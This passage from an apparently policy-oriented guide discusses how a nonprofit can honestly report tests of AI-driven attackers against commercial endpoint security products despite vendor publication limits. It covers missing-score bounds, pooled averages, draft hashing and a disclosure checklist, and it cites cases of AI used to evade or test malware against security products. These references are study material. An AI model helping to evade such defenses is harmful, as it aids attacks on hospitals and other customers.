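Suppose the nonprofit tests six products, and they detect 90%, 80%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 30% of intrusions, an average of 60%. The vendors of the three weakest products then refuse to allow publication, so the report includes only the other three, which average 80%. Every published number is correct, but a reader would conclude that attackers escape detection 20% of the time, when the real figure for these six products is 40%.

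If the report states that three of six products are missing, readers can work out how far off the published average might be. The published rates add up to 240. If the missing products caught nothing, the average for all six would be 240 ÷ 6 = 40%. If they caught everything, it would be 540 ÷ 6 = 90%. A skeptical reader might assume that no missing product beat the worst published one, which lowers the top of the range to 75%. The range is wide, but it includes the true average of 60% and gives readers reason not to rely on the 80%.

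By the same calculation, one refusal among many products hardly matters. If 19 of 20 products average 80%, the average for all 20 must be between 76% and 81%, whatever the missing product scored.

The report should also say when each vendor refused, because vendors who refuse a week after seeing their scores are much more likely to have removed the worst results than vendors who refuse before the test. If three vendors had dropped out for reasons unrelated to their scores, the remaining three products could have been any of 20 combinations, only one of which averages 80%.

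The missing scores affect some readers more than others. A hospital choosing a new product could still safely pick the one that scored 90%, but a hospital already running the one that scored 30% would get no warning. A government relying on the published scores would greatly overestimate how well companies can detect AI attackers.

#### Pooling the missing results

A vendor that won't let the nonprofit publish its product's score may still agree to have it included in an average. If the three reluctant vendors let the nonprofit report that their products averaged 40%, readers could calculate the true average for all six products. Those three vendors' individual scores would stay private, so the hospital using the weakest product still wouldn't know that it was the weakest.

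The nonprofit has to check whether readers can calculate a withheld result by subtraction. Suppose five vendors agree to publish and only the weakest refuses. If the report also gives the six-product average of 60%, anyone can multiply 60 by six, subtract the five published rates, which total 330, and get the missing 30%. If a pooled average covers only two unpublished products, each vendor can use its own score to calculate its rival's. A pooled average should therefore cover at least three unpublished products, and the vendors' agreements should state this minimum.

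Pooling results across products works better for findings about attackers than for findings about the products themselves. TrustedSec's *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed* reports that AI cut the time needed to reverse engineer five commercial endpoint products from weeks to days. Readers can use that finding without knowing the product names because it describes the researchers' work. But an average detection rate of 60% doesn't match any of the six products in the example, so it doesn't help a buyer choose one.

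### Reporting only the AI model's success

AI evaluators often report what the model achieved and leave the defenses out. For example, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results are useful for comparing models, and a security vendor has no grounds to object if the test didn't use its product.

The nonprofit's case is more complicated because its range does contain the product. If the nonprofit reports that the model reached its goal in 12 of 50 attempts on a network with one endpoint product, the vendor could argue that this result is performance data. Adding that the model succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts without the product would make the report more informative, but it would also strengthen the vendor's argument, because the difference measures how much the product helped.

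If the nonprofit has no permission to disclose any results with the product, it should publish only the attack attempts made without the product, which the security vendor's contract doesn't cover. These attempts don't answer the nonprofit's original question, but they show that the attacker was capable enough to make the full test worthwhile.

### Sharing privately or publishing later

Giving a vendor the results for its own product rarely causes trouble and may lead to a fix. Sharing them with a government usually requires permission, but a national cybersecurity agency could press the vendor for a fix or warn hospitals directly. In either case, the public has to trust that the results were shared, so the nonprofit can help by publishing the date, the recipient and the number of products covered, if its contracts allow that.

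Delaying publication gives the vendor time to close a gap, but it also makes the result older. Yuan and colleagues reran all 71 successful programs one to four weeks after the original test, giving each product a day to update first. Sixty-two still worked. Five of the 13 that had beaten Kaspersky's product now failed, but every program that had beaten Trend Micro, Sophos or Bitdefender still succeeded. So a month-old ranking could be unfair to a vendor that updates quickly, even though most of the gaps would still be open.

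The nonprofit can deal with this by replaying the missed attacks shortly before publication and reporting both the original and replay results. If Falcon missed 12 of 50 attacks, the nonprofit would need 12 copies of its range, or 480 devices. Licensing them for a month would cost about $9,600 at list price.

Readers of a delayed report may also wonder whether somebody softened it during the wait. The nonprofit can address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the first draft on the day it finishes it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the results, but changing even one digit in the file changes the string. When the nonprofit later releases the first draft with the final version, readers can recalculate the hash to confirm that the draft is the original, then compare the two versions to see every change. If the vendor has required redactions,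 the public can't make this check, but the outside expert named in the agreement can.

### Adding a product that anyone can test

In 2021, Snowflake answered a rival's benchmark by publishing its own result and saying anyone could repeat it for about $300. According to Small Datum, Snowflake's terms at the time did not ban publishing results, so skeptics could check the claim and publish what they found.

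The nonprofit could offer something similar by running the same attacks against a product that readers can install themselves, such as Wazuh, or the free version of Elastic's endpoint product, Elastic Defend, if Elastic's license allows publication. Palk (2026), in *Improving Your Simple Windows Domain for Offensive Testing*, recommends Elastic Defend for practice networks, partly because some vendors may not want their products in a lab built for evading them.

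Readers need to know which edition of Elastic's product the nonprofit used. Palk explains that the free version detects and blocks malware and collects activity records, but that users have to start a trial to get memory analysis and detection of malicious behavior. In *BypassGym*, 13 of 15 runs beat the product. Yuan and colleagues give its version number but not its settings, so readers can't tell whether the trial features were on.

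An open test can make a restricted report about Falcon easier to believe, although it won't show whether Falcon works. If the nonprofit releases one 40-host copy of its range, the scoring code and the full Wazuh results, others can check that the range works and that the nonprofit counts alerts honestly. They then need to trust the nonprofit only about the commercial product's results.

### A disclosure checklist

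The nonprofit should answer the questions in this table in every report, including anonymous ones. Readers can use the last column to decide how much weight to give the results.

| Item | What the assessor should state | What the reader should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Contract type | Standard license, trial, research license or cooperation agreement | Could the vendor have stopped this report? |
| Vendor funding | Fees, free licenses, discounts and staff time | Would a bad score have cost the assessor money? |
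| Review rights | Who saw the draft, for how long, and what they could demand | Could anyone remove an unfavorable result? |
| Changes after review | A dated list, with the old and new figures | Did the changes mostly help the vendor? |
| Products withheld | How many, and whether each vendor refused before or after seeing its score | How far could the missing scores move the average? |
| Version and configuration | Edition, version, settings, operating system and test dates | Is this what my organization runs? |
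| Scoring | What counted as detection, and the number of attempts | Would my team have seen the alert in time? |

An older IBM license that Dan Luu quotes let customers publish benchmarks if they disclosed the complete method, including configuration files, installed the latest updates, and followed IBM's tuning advice. A vendor worried about badly run tests could set these conditions instead of banning publication.

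For the six-product example, the nonprofit could print this note next to the average:

> The Nonprofit tested six products under research licenses and paid list price for all six. Three vendors refused to allow publication after seeing their scores. The 80% average covers only the other three products, and the average for all six could be from 40% to 90%. Vendors had 30 days to review the draft. The Nonprofit corrected one software version number and changed no scores.

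The nonprofit needs the right to say this much, so its agreements should allow it to disclose the number and timing of refusals.

The nonprofit can't answer every question in full if it keeps the product anonymous. It could state that it used the vendor's current release and default settings instead of giving an exact version number. It should tell readers that it left out details to protect the product's identity, because otherwise they may assume that it didn't record them.

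### Whether secrecy protects customers

Vendors have a reasonable argument for keeping detection gaps secret. A hospital can't replace its endpoint product quickly, and publishing what the product misses could help attackers before the vendor has a fix. Even a low score with no technical detail might encourage criminals to look for that product's customers.

Attackers can already test malware against commercial security products without the vendor's permission. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Leverage AI to Develop Automated Malware Testing Platform* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to build and test malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. According to Aviatrix, a cloud security company, Sophos' own researchers discovered this and found that the attackers had set up several virtual machines for the purpose. A publication ban therefore mostly stops customers from learning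 what a determined attacker can find out anyway.

This argument has limits, because the criminals in that case had to do work that a detailed public report would save others. Detection rates and descriptions of how to get past a product therefore deserve different treatment. A criminal who knows that a product catches 76% of attacks still doesn't know how to carry out one of the other 24%, but might learn how from a full log of a missed attack.

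Researchers differ on how much to release. Karantzas and Patsakis printed code from their attacks so that others could reproduce the results. Yuan and colleagues plan to release their test system and data but withhold ready-to-run programs. The second approach is safer, and other researchers with their own licenses could still repeat the test.

The nonprofit should publish product names, detection rates and settings wherever its contracts allow, and give the vendor the logs of missed attacks privately. It can describe those attacks publicly in general terms, such as "the attacker used a stolen administrator account". If even a general description would expose a serious gap the vendor hasn't fixed, the nonprofit should withhold it until an agreed date but still publish the detection rate on time.
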